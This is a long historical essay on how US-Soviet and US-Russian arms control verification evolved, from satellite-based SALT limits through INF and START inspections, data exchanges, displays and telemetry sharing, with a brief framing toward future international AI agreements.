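# How arms control verification became more intrusive, from satellites to on-site inspection, and what this predicts for AI agreements

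## What verification does and what makes it intrusive

Arms control verification means judging whether a state is keeping an agreement to limit or give up weapons. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, some with extensive provisions for checking and others with little more than a promise to report. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on strategic nuclear weapons (roughly, those able to reach the other's homeland) in 1972, they relied on satellites and other remote sensors, without on-site inspections. By 1997, foreign inspectors had worked at missile bases, army garrisons and chemical plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, had new rules for visiting places it did not normally inspect.

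Part of that access has since disappeared. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. An international agreement to limit AI would face the same problem that arms negotiators faced for decades. The country checking compliance wants to see enough to be sure of it, while the country being checked does not want to show more than it must.

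### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information, and verification means judging, from all the evidence available, whether a party is keeping the agreement, though people often use the words as synonyms. For example, photographing a new missile silo by satellite is monitoring. Officials then verify compliance by deciding whether the silo breaks the treaty, and they may disagree even when they all trust the photograph.

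That judgement is partly political. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a guide for diplomats, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) point out that certainty is impossible. Each government decides how large a violation would have to be to matter and how likely detection must be. The standard also tightens as arsenals shrink. Hiding ten per cent of 4,000 warheads would matter much less than hiding ten per cent of 100, and if all other warheads had been eliminated, one or two hidden ones could matter a great deal.

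Enforcement is what the other parties do about a violation, and good monitoring does not guarantee it. A government may hesitate even to announce what it has found, because a public accusation can reveal the intelligence technique behind it, as the RAND analyst Perry noted in *The Faces of Verification* (1977).

### The tools

The basic verification tool of the American and Soviet treaties is national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars, seismic stations and other remote sensors, used without entering the other's territory. The phrase grew out of the test-ban talks of the early 1960s. According to Perry, the Soviets contributed the word "technical", which could mean very little or a great deal. Treaties that depend on these sensors usually include a promise not to hide things from them. Under cooperative measures, the monitored state also makes remote monitoring easier,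 for example by displaying its bombers in the open or sharing data from its missile tests.

On-site inspection means a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place under the inspected state's control. In a routine inspection, the team visits a declared site under an agreed schedule or quota, without any accusation of a violation. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one party demands because it suspects another of a violation. In portal monitoring, resident inspectors continuously watch a factory's exits and check what leaves. Only the IAEA has complementary access, which is the right to visit places beyond those where it inspects declared nuclear material. This right comes from the Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplement to the agency's inspection agreements.

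Managed access is a set of rules for conducting an inspection. The host may cover sensitive equipment, restrict the route through a building or offer other evidence, provided that the inspectors can still answer the question they came to resolve.

None of these tools is very effective alone. In the treaties of the late 1980s and after, the parties first exchanged lists of how many weapons of each type they kept at each site. An inspection team then picked a site from the list at short notice and counted the weapons there. The team did not have to visit every site, because a government that had falsified its list could not know which one the team would choose.

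This procedure tests correctness, or whether what a state declared is true. It does much less to test completeness, or whether the state declared everything. Inspectors counting missiles at listed bases will not find one kept in an unlisted shed. Mayhew and colleagues consider this a main difference between arms control, which has mostly dealt with declared weapons, and the IAEA's work against the spread of nuclear weapons, where inspectors have to ask what a declaration leaves out. Checking completeness requires broader access, which is harder to get.

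### The parts of intrusiveness

Intrusiveness is how far a measure reaches into places, objects and information that the inspected party would otherwise keep closed. One can roughly rank treaties by intrusiveness, but the word covers at least six separate things, and a negotiator can concede one while refusing another.

| Part | Less intrusive | More intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Only sites on an agreed list | Any site, declared or not |
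| Notice | Weeks | Hours |
| Number of visits | A small yearly quota | No limit, or inspectors who stay |
| Instruments | Eyes and a tape measure | Radiation detectors, samples for a laboratory |
| Who inspects | Staff of an international body | Officers of the rival state |
| Refusal | The host may say no | The host must admit the team |

The row on who inspects is the most debatable. A rival's officers know what to look for and report to their own military planners, so most states would rather admit international staff. But some governments object more to an international body, because it is an authority they do not control. The number of visits can hold up a treaty by itself. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of underground nuclear tests in principle but could not agree on how many. Instruments matter because inspection protocols generally forbid whatever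 they do not expressly allow, as Mayhew and colleagues describe, so inspectors may be unable to bring a detector that nobody thought to list.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, was about as strict as a treaty can be on the number of visits. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched its gate all year round, and Soviet inspectors did the same in the United States. But the treaty was lenient on places, because inspectors could enter only the sites named in its documents. If either side had hidden missiles anywhere else, the other had to rely on satellites to find them.

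### The transparency-security trade-off

States limit intrusiveness partly because inspections cost money and interrupt work. The deeper reason is that inspectors see things they did not come for. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) give the example of inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons, and who may also learn how best to attack it and what else its owner keeps there. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is likely enough to detect cheating but does not give the monitoring side too large a military advantage. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal too much, and then no agreement is possible, even though a limit on weapons would leave both sides better off. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and analyze it with a formal model of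 bargaining.

CIA analysts had met the same difficulty in 1951. In a top-secret estimate, *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*, they considered a plan for the two superpowers to count and inspect all of each other's forces in phases, including atomic weapons. They wanted the fullest possible disclosure from the Soviet Union and the smallest possible risk to the United States, aims they called "largely contradictory" in a passage quoted in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article. More frequent, thorough and unrestricted inspections would let Moscow conceal less, but would also let Soviet inspectors learn more American secrets.

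The CIA analysts proposed opening some information to inspectors and withholding the rest. Inspectors would count weapons as freely as possible, recording numbers, types and sizes, but would not examine technical specifications or performance. Research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons would stay outside the scheme. The two countries would disclose the least sensitive facts first and take each step on the same day. The analysts accepted that the United States would also learn less about Soviet weapons as a result. This approach is close to what later negotiators called managed access.

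The analysts also tried to work out which side would gain more from inspection. The Soviet Union already knew far more about the United States than the United States knew about it, so early inspections would probably favour Washington. Inspectors would also pick up incidental knowledge about the economy, the training of troops and the upkeep of equipment, and a closed country had more of that to give away. In atomic research, however, the analysts thought detailed inspection would let the Soviet Union "gain heavily". In the end, they doubted that anyone could keep the phases separate in practice. Because they started out convinced that Moscow would sign in bad faith, their estimate is poor evidence of Soviet intentions, but it is much better evidence that American officials privately regarded inspection as a danger to their own side.

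### Two early refusals

By 1951 the two governments had already failed once to reach an agreement. In March 1946 the American *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, considered letting each country run its own nuclear industry and sending inspectors to check. It rejected this as too weak and proposed an international agency that would do nuclear work itself as well as police others.

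On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). International ownership was meant to make verification simple. Any government that had its own enrichment plant would be in clear violation, so nobody would have to work out what the plant was for (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Inspectors would still need free access, especially to check for secret mining.

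Baruch added enforcement to this. He wanted swift and certain penalties that no great power could veto. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a convention banning atomic weapons first and measures to ensure that everyone observed it afterwards. Each proposal favored the side that made it. Baruch's would have let foreigners survey Soviet territory while only the United States had atomic bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up those bombs before anyone could look inside the Soviet Union. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how the disagreement then hardened. Washington saw a promise to disarm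 without controls as an empty gesture, while Moscow saw controls without disarmament as tantamount to espionage.

Gentler terms might not have saved the plan. Soviet cables in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

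In 1955 President Eisenhower made a narrower proposal, called "Open Skies". The United States and the Soviet Union would let each other's reconnaissance aircraft fly freely over their territory and would exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments. The stated purpose was to reduce the fear of surprise attack, and SIPRI cites documentary evidence that senior American officials did hold that fear. The same documents show that the United States already had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces first, but its bomber command lacked accurate information about where the targets were, which free overflight would have provided.

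Moscow rejected the proposal as a cover for spying. The objection was reasonable whether or not the offer was honest, because the photographs that would have calmed a nervous general in Washington would also have told a bomber crew where to go. (Many people believe that the Americans expected a refusal when they made the offer.)

### Why the open society asked and the closed one refused

According to Perry, the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection in all its arms talks with the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1970. The Soviets usually replied that any inspection before general and complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage.

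This is largely because the two countries started with very different amounts of information. Shearer (1984), in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control*, lists public sources available to Soviet analysts: congressional hearings, the Pentagon's annual reports and *Aviation Week*. Shearer, an Air Force colonel, also thought there was practically no chance that a secret American programme to break a treaty would get the approval and money it needed. American analysts had no comparable public sources on the Soviet Union, and they had to convince the Senate and the public, as well as themselves, that it was complying. Inspections would therefore have given Washington much more new information than Moscow.

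The risks were just as uneven, because secrecy protected Soviet forces and an inspector who learned where they were would remove some of that protection. The main Soviet worry, according to a 1963 paper written for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and cited by Coe and Vaynman, was that access to territory might reveal targets for a first strike. The paper ranked the leadership's dislike of outside authority on Soviet soil second. At the United Nations in 1959, Soviet diplomats had conceded that inspectors would need access to military sites, but warned that what inspectors learned could damage national security as long as disarmament was incomplete. They suggested that inspection should grow in step with disarmament.

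In the same year, the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in the Antarctic Treaty, where it had no military secrets to lose, so ideology or habit does not explain all this well. Moscow was also sometimes willing to discuss inspectors, though some American officials used to say it never would. In a compilation that SIPRI reports, 6 of 9 Soviet verification proposals included intrusive measures, as did 20 of 22 American ones.

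We cannot tell from such counts how many of the proposals were sincere. Each side sometimes asked for things it knew the other would refuse, to shift the blame for failure. While Moscow kept refusing inspections, Washington could demand them without deciding whether it would accept them at home. A senator suggested that Americans were probably unwilling to have communists running around their defence plants. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, replied that he was not sure Lockheed would like to see Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

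## SALT: limits that satellites could check

In 1972 the two governments avoided the dispute over inspectors by limiting only what they could count from outside. On 26 May, in Moscow, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had begun in 1969. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A later protocol cut this to one site. The Interim Agreement, often called SALT I, barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and capped the launchers on submarines. A launcher here means the silo or submarine tube that holds and fires a missile.

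### The 1964 freeze

Eight years earlier, in January 1964, President Johnson had proposed a more ambitious agreement, under which the two countries would freeze their strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing numbers. The American plan called for extensive on-site inspection, as Coe and Vaynman describe in the appendix to their article. Inspectors were needed because the freeze covered the missiles themselves, which a country can build and store indoors.

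American officials did not really want such inspections at home. In June 1964 the senior officials who settled arms control policy met to approve a paper on verifying the freeze. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Actions* shows that they still disagreed about how to control launchers and whether spot inspections would need aircraft overhead. They decided not to add guidance systems and re-entry vehicles (the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere) to the list of controlled parts. They also asked for a secret annex on the risk to intelligence sources. Officials worried that year that inspectors checking re-entry vehicles might learn about American warheads and the decoys that protected them. One senior official later said that inspecting each other's inventories was no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians.

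The Soviet Union was still refusing the freeze in July 1964, when a British minister told Parliament that there had been no progress "because the Russians still will not accept the proposal" (Hansard, 1964). Moscow gave the inspections as its reason, but Sidney Graybeal, an American official who worked on SALT from the start, suspected another. In testimony published in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), he pointed out that the Soviet Union was well behind in 1964 and that a freeze would have kept it there. At one stage of the freeze talks, Soviet negotiators had themselves proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them.

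### Fitting the limit to the sensor

Graybeal testified that officials in Washington turned around 1966 from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, because American sensors could monitor launchers more easily. Silos are large construction projects that stay in place, and missile submarines eventually have to leave their shipyards, so analysts could count both in satellite photographs. They could not count missiles in storage, so SALT did not limit those. The negotiators used launchers as a proxy for the missiles they cared about.

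According to Perry, some American arms control officials were arguing by 1965 that satellites and other remote sensors would be enough to verify a limit on launchers. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, suggested as much in public in October 1967. From the summer of 1968 the government was privately ready to do without close inspection, but it kept publicly asking for it until 1970, when the Soviet Union flatly refused to discuss it further.

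Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of SALT, after the failure of the freeze, to better satellites. The United States was already photographing the Soviet Union from space in 1964, so the relevant change was that satellites improved. But the Soviet Union had also caught up in missile numbers by 1972, which removed its other reason for refusing. Catching up would not explain why the negotiators switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, so that switch is better evidence for Coe and Vaynman's view than SALT's success is.

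### Three promises

Article XII of the ABM Treaty, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, contains the treaty's verification clauses, and the Interim Agreement has almost the same text. Each country would check compliance with its own national technical means, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Each promised not to interfere with the other's means when they were used in this way, and not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification.

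The ban on interference covered acts such as destroying a satellite or dazzling its cameras. In 1975 American newspapers reported that the Soviets had blinded satellites with lasers, but government analysts traced the flashes to fires along broken natural gas pipelines.

The concealment clause did not require either country to change its existing practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could presumably continue to do so. This exception left room for argument. During 1974 the Americans saw a substantial increase in Soviet concealment around strategic weapons. It had not yet stopped them from verifying anything, but they complained that it might if it kept spreading. By early 1975 they had concluded that it was no longer spreading.

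These promises gave legal protection to a form of spying. A Soviet writer had declared in 1960 that collecting intelligence by satellite was unlawful. But three years later, Perry reports, the Soviet leader Khrushchev suggested to Belgium's foreign minister that satellites could replace inspectors in checking a nuclear test ban.

### Treaties about secret satellites

The verification clauses refer to "national technical means" and do not mention satellites. This wording let diplomats protect the satellites without acknowledging them or describing what they could do. The United States did not officially admit to having reconnaissance satellites until President Carter did so in a speech in October 1978, more than six years after the signing in Moscow, although informed people had known for years.

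The disadvantage was that nobody defined what the treaties protected. In 1970 Soviet negotiators said they would distinguish between permitted means and espionage, and gave flights by the American U-2 spy plane as an example of espionage. Perry notes that the Americans never established whether the Soviets objected to an aircraft in their airspace or to the detail in its photographs. The American delegation chose not to press the question. If the objection was to the detail, the Soviets could later have declared that a new satellite's photographs were too detailed for the treaties to protect it.

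Some officials thought the vagueness was useful. Graybeal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that Soviet uncertainty about what the Americans could detect was one of the best deterrents to cheating. He was also glad that the treaties did not define "deliberate concealment" too precisely. The Soviets could have learned from a precise definition which signals American analysts needed, and their engineers could have designed around the definition.

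Secrecy made it harder to persuade the public that the agreements were safe. Graybeal testified in a closed session, and the government deleted passages before releasing the transcript. Senator Charles Percy complained mildly that senators had to base their judgement on secret evidence and then assure voters that it had convinced them.

### A private place for doubts

A satellite photograph can show a new hole in the ground without showing what it is for. The two governments therefore set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where either side could raise a suspicion without accusing the other of a violation, and the other could volunteer information in reply. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, with a commissioner and a deputy from each side. Its proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

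In 1973, the Americans saw the Soviets building silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have broken the Interim Agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviets replied that the silos were hardened posts for controlling launches. The Americans kept watching and asking questions, and they closed the matter in early 1977 because their own intelligence supported the Soviet account. In another case, a Soviet air-defence radar, part of the SA-5 system, appeared to be tracking ballistic missiles in test flights, which might have been a first step towards a forbidden missile defence. The Soviets denied testing it for that purpose. The activity stopped soon after the Americans raised the question.

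The Soviets also had complaints. From 1973, American crews working on Minuteman missile silos covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, roughly four times the size of the largest they had used before. The Americans said the shelters kept out the weather, but they also hid the silo from above for up to four weeks. Graybeal thought this was the only legitimate complaint the Soviets made. In 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, but the Soviets said even the smaller ones impeded verification.

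Graybeal knew of one clear Soviet breach, a missed deadline. The Soviet Union could have more than 740 launchers on submarines only if it dismantled older launchers to make up for them. The commission had agreed that this must happen within four months of a new submarine's first sea trials, and that a launcher counted as dismantled when restoring it would take longer than building a new one. In early 1976 the Soviets fell behind on 41 launchers. They admitted this before the Americans raised it, and promised to send no more such submarines to sea until they had caught up.

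An episode from the previous year gives some idea of how well the Americans could count. CIA analysts had predicted that the Soviets would report being 6 launchers over the 740 mark. The Soviets reported being 23 over, and when the analysts checked again, they found that the higher figure was right. The difference depended on whether one submarine had begun its trials.

The commission could do little where the two sides had never agreed on a rule. The Interim Agreement barred them from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the Soviets had refused to define "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced its own definition. The Soviets then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced. American sensors detected the difference, but the larger missile did not violate the agreement. James Schlesinger, then secretary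 of defense, conceded that he was not sure an American interpretation of an American statement could bind the Soviets.

Melvin Laird, a former secretary of defense, wrote that Moscow was violating its agreements flagrantly and repeatedly. Graybeal replied that Laird had exaggerated. As a former commissioner, Graybeal had a reason to defend the commission's record, but the State Department's published account of the individual disputes mostly supports him.

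### SALT II: counting by type

The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads. By the 1970s both countries were fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. Perry judged that national technical means could not distinguish a missile with MIRVs from a similar single-warhead missile.

SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, nevertheless limited MIRVs. It capped missile launchers and bombers at a combined 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Mayhew and colleagues list a sublimit of 1,200 launchers for ballistic missiles with MIRVs, at most 820 of them for ICBMs.

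Article II of the treaty made these limits checkable by counting weapons by type. Once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. Once it had tested a type of launcher with such missiles, every launcher of that type counted against the MIRV limit, whatever was inside. If a country had 100 silos of one tested type and put single-warhead missiles in 40 of them, all 100 still counted. This overstated some forces, but it meant that nobody had to look inside a missile's nose cone to check the count.

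The rule worked because flight tests are hard to hide. A long-range missile crosses thousands of kilometres in view of radars and ships, and it radios back measurements that the other side could intercept unless they were encrypted. Nobody could tell from outside what a silo held, so the negotiators based the rule on whether that type of missile had ever flown with several warheads, which the other side could usually determine.

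Perry doubted that testing was such a reliable sign. Both countries had put missiles into service before fully testing them, and a careful test programme need not reveal everything a missile could do. Graybeal answered that a government that skipped the proper tests would have a less reliable weapon, and Perry acknowledged that Soviet officers might be unwilling to take that risk. The rule could not exclude a hidden MIRV force, but the force's own commanders would have had reason to distrust it.

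Verification also depended on telling one type of launcher from another. In November 1978 Soviet negotiators complained that they could not distinguish the silos of the single-warhead Minuteman II from those of the Minuteman III, which had MIRVs, and that American shelters over the silos made the problem worse. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and SALT II banned any that impeded verification.

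This approach worked less well for other weapons, such as cruise missiles. SALT II had special rules for those with a range above 600 kilometres, but Perry thought no feasible inspection, let alone a satellite, could establish a cruise missile's range. According to an article he cites, adding 15 or 20 centimetres of fuselage for fuel could double the range.

SALT II never entered into force. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Senate never voted on ratification. In *Verification*, Krass (1985) blames both the Senate and Presidents Carter and Reagan for this. Each government said it would observe the treaty's terms as long as the other did, but this arrangement broke down in the mid-1980s.

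### What remained unchecked

Under SALT, either country could build as many missiles as it liked, as long as it did not add launchers. Nobody monitored the factories from inside or counted the missiles in storage, and the size of a silo did not show how quickly its crew could reload it. Perry thought that a country could hide most of the work of developing, producing and even deploying a new weapon. The main exceptions were the final tests and training. The Americans were confident because they assumed that the Soviets could not hide an expansion long enough to threaten the strategic balance.

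Mobile launchers were the most serious gap. The Interim Agreement did not ban mobile ICBMs. The United States declared that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's purpose, but this was another statement that did not bind Moscow. Perry thought that sensors might be able to check a complete ban on such missiles but probably not a numerical limit. One photograph of a missile proves a violation of a ban, but to check a limit of, say, 200, analysts have to find nearly all of the missiles and avoid counting any twice, while crews drive them around at night. In the 1980s, this difficulty became a main reason for sending inspectors.

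## Cooperative measures that help satellites see more

A country that refuses inspectors can still make itself easier to watch from outside. When Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna, they also signed a joint statement on future talks, which the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces. The statement called for "cooperative measures" to back up national technical means where appropriate. The Soviet Union therefore accepted the principle eight years before it agreed to American inspectors at its missile bases. Over the next three decades, the two countries exchanged data about their weapons, displayed some of them in the open and shared the radio signals from missile tests.

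### From totals to lists

SALT II came with an agreed table of each side's strategic arms in ten categories. It listed 1,054 ICBM launchers for the United States and 1,398 for the Soviet Union as of 1 November 1978. The table gave no locations, so it did not help analysts decide where to look, but it gave both sides the same starting numbers. If American analysts had counted 1,410 Soviet launchers, they would have learned of the disagreement at once rather than years later in an argument over the limit.

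The table was useful only if satellite photographs could show which category each weapon belonged to. For example, the Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, originally a type of heavy bomber, as tankers. The agreed statements in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) record its promise to give them "functionally related observable differences" within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The differences had to be visible to satellites and indicate that the aircraft could not do a bomber's job, so repainting them would not have been enough.

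The INF Treaty listed missiles by location instead of giving only totals. Its data memorandum, included in the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987), gives the coordinates of missile bases and the number of missiles and launchers at each. The two governments updated the figures every six months. Intermediate-range missiles could be only in listed deployment areas, at listed support facilities or in transit between them, and the owner had to report each move within 48 hours after it ended.

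The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed in July 1991, applied the same method to long-range weapons. Each mobile ICBM received a serial number. A country had to give at least 24 hours' notice before relocating a mobile launcher and confirm its arrival within 48 hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The governments could publish much of the START data, but they agreed to withhold from the public the coordinates and site diagrams they gave each other.

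New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, extended serial numbers to all the ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers it covered. In its first 11 months, the two countries exchanged more than 1,700 notifications. But they no longer had to report when mobile missiles left their bases for exercises.

A declaration is little use unless both sides agree on what to count. In the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States and Russia promised to cut their deployed strategic warheads to no more than 2,200 each by the end of 2012, but they did not define which warheads counted. Each government declared its own number, and the Congressional Research Service points out that neither could confirm the other's.

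### Comparing a base with its photograph

The INF memorandum places the Soviet base at Postavy, in what is now Belarus, for example, at 55°09′47″ N, 26°54′21″ E and lists nine SS-20 missiles, nine mobile launchers and nine launcher shelters there. The corners of the surrounding deployment area, where the launchers could operate, enclose roughly 1,500 square kilometres.

Suppose an American analyst has a photograph of nine shelters and no list. There may be nine launchers in the area, or more in the forest. The analyst has to search the whole area, and then the rest of the Soviet Union, without ever knowing whether the search is complete.

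With the list, the analyst can compare satellite photographs against the declaration. If the list gives nine shelters at a site, a tenth would need an explanation. A launcher 300 kilometres outside every listed area would be a violation unless it was in transit and the Soviet government had reported the move as required. One photograph could then prove cheating, as it could under a complete ban, because the list in effect bans launchers everywhere else. This removes much of the difficulty Perry saw in checking a numerical limit on mobile missiles.

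Road-mobile launchers were kept in shelters with roofs, so a photograph of nine closed shelters could mean that all nine launchers were inside, or that six were inside and three were elsewhere. Under the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, these launchers had to be based in restricted areas of at most five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each. The shelters in an area could not have room for more launchers than the country had declared there, so an analyst who counted the shelters knew the most launchers they could hold, though not whether they were full.

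### Opening the roofs

The INF negotiators dealt with closed roofs by letting each side ask the other to open them. The rule applied to bases for road-mobile missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometres, which the treaty did not restrict, and was meant to deter anyone from hiding banned missiles among them. It excluded former SS-20 bases because inspectors could already visit those, and covered bases they could not enter. The rule was reciprocal, but only the Soviet Union had such bases because the United States never deployed mobile ICBMs.

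START's version covered more kinds of weapon and gave the host more time.

| | INF Treaty | START |
|---|---|---|
| What the host displays | All missiles on launchers at one base | Road-mobile launchers, missile trains or bombers, as requested |
| Display begins | Within 6 hours of the request | Within 12 hours |
| Display ends | 12 hours after the request | 18 hours after the request |
| Requests per year | 6 | 7 |
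| Limit on bases | One base at a time | Each base at most twice a year |

Under both treaties a display could last as little as six hours, so the requesting side had to time its request to suit its satellites. Because notice was short, any surplus launcher that a crew drove away before the display began would be on the road just when the other side had reason to watch.

A START request for road-mobile launchers could cover no more than 10 per cent of the other side's deployed total, so a government that used all seven requests on them would see at most 70 per cent in a year. As with inspections, the host did not know which base the other side would pick next. For bombers, the host had to bring every aircraft at the chosen air base into the open, except those it could not readily move, which it had to identify within 12 hours. After a major bomber exercise, the other side could request one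 display that did not count towards the seven.

The INF right to request displays lasted three years at most, so it ended by June 1991. START did not enter into force until December 1994. For about three and a half years in between, a period that included the breakup of the Soviet Union, neither treaty gave either side a right to ask for open roofs.

Under START, each side also had to leave eliminated weapons in view for a time so that the other's satellites could record them. American workers cut retired B-52 bombers into pieces and left the wreckage in the Arizona desert. This is perhaps the easiest thing for a satellite to verify, because a photograph of a bomber without wings or a tail shows that it is out of service, while a bomber missing from a photograph may only have flown somewhere else.

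### Reading missile tests

Telemetry consists of the measurements a missile radios back during a test flight. Anyone who can receive and interpret them can work out how long the engines burned, how much the missile weighed and how many times it manoeuvred to release a re-entry vehicle.

SALT II created a need for such facts. The treaty let each side introduce only one new type of light ICBM, and it counted a missile as new if, among other things, its launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent from that of existing types. Throw-weight, which a satellite photograph cannot show, is the weight of what the missile delivers: the re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that releases them and any decoys.

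Measuring a missile's acceleration can help analysts work out the mass of its load. Suppose that a missile's last stage pushes with a force of 200,000 newtons and, just as its fuel runs out, accelerates at 50 metres per second squared. If we ignore gravity, mass is force divided by acceleration, so the stage and its load together have a mass of 4,000 kilograms. If the empty stage accounts for 1,000 kilograms of that, the load is 3,000 kilograms.

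The same measurements also help an adversary estimate the missile's accuracy, which SALT II did not limit. Krass discusses the resulting dispute in *Technology and politics*, a chapter of his 1985 SIPRI book. Under SALT II each side could encrypt its telemetry except when this impeded verification, but the treaty did not specify which measurements the other side needed, so the country doing the testing decided for itself. Naming the measurements could have shown Soviet engineers what to hide, the same risk that Graybeal saw in defining "deliberate concealment".

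The Soviet Union had begun encrypting telemetry in the mid-1970s, after learning through espionage how much American satellites could pick up, and reports of encryption increased steadily from 1977. In January 1984 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating the SALT II understanding. His legal case was weak, because the treaty had never entered into force and the understanding allowed some encryption. Krass also notes that hiding a silo from a satellite takes elaborate camouflage, whereas a good cipher easily makes a radio signal unreadable. Governments could rely on satellite photographs partly because they were hard to block, but they could rely on telemetry only if the testing side cooperated.

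START replaced the vague exception with a near-ban. The testing side had to broadcast all its telemetry and could not encrypt it, jam it, send it in a narrow beam or store it in a capsule for later recovery. START exempted up to eleven flight tests a year, but mostly just for data from the re-entry vehicles and other parts at the front of the missile. Neither side could encrypt data on how the missile's stages worked.

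It also had to hand over recordings within 65 days of each test and explain how to decode them. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* gave the other side the right to acquire suitable playback equipment. The testing country had to supply a record of the missile's acceleration, accurate where possible to better than a tenth of a metre per second squared. In the example above, an error of that size would change the estimated load by about 8 kilograms.

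The host had to identify only the measurements on the tapes that were needed to work out acceleration, stage separation and the release of re-entry vehicles. The other side received many more numbers without labels. This was a kind of managed access for data, since it let the other side check throw-weight and warheads under the treaty but made the data harder to use for other purposes.

In the New START talks, Russia resisted continuing this arrangement. It was developing new missiles while the United States was occasionally testing old ones, so Russia would have revealed more. The two sides compromised by agreeing to share telemetry from equal numbers of launches, up to five a year. The treaty's telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, barred encryption on launches a side offered for exchange but allowed any method of concealment on the rest. The exchange excluded data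 from re-entry vehicles. Every year from 2012 to 2019, the two sides agreed to exchange data on only one launch each, according to the treaty commission's decisions, also published by the department.

An article in The Daily Signal argued that sharing telemetry from one launch when the treaty allowed five undermined the value of the exchange. PIR Center's *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (2021), a Russian account, attributes the telemetry provision to the US Senate, which wanted it as a confidence-building measure, and adds that the exchanges were too few to help the United States improve its missile defences. The critics were right that the United States would learn less about new Russian missiles. But New START did not limit throw-weight or count each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads it had carried in tests. Robert Gates, then secretary of defense,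 said the United States did not need telemetry to verify the treaty.

### The cost to the host

These measures were easier to accept than inspectors because the host kept control of what the other side saw. During a display, a satellite can photograph the tops of launchers or aircraft for a few hours, but it cannot look inside a workshop or question a technician. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service reports that START inspectors picked up useful information about weapons, facilities and procedures that was not directly related to the treaty's limits.

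Inspectors are also more trouble. Under START, each side could list up to 400 inspectors and 300 resident monitors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. The host had to give them visas and much of the legal protection that diplomats have. Some teams could land with only 16 hours' notice and, four hours later, name the site they wanted to visit.

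Cooperative measures still carried military risks. Mobile missiles survive an attack because the enemy does not know where they are, and lists and displays both partly reveal their locations. The negotiators reduced the danger by making the disclosures temporary. Launchers could leave once a display ended, and neither side could request a display at a base whose missiles were away on an exercise. During an "operational dispersal", when a country sent its forces out of their bases for real rather than for an exercise, START let it suspend inspections and most notifications. Telemetry was harder to make safe in this way, because what an adversary learns about a missile's performance stays useful for as long as the missile is in service.

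### What stayed hidden

Nobody can request a display of a missile hidden in an unlisted warehouse, and the missile sends no telemetry unless it flies. Hidden missiles worried American officials in the 1980s because they did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had already built. Serial numbers helped only if the country reported them honestly. Some critics of New START objected that Russia itself supplied the numbers, so the United States could not be sure that each belonged to only one missile.

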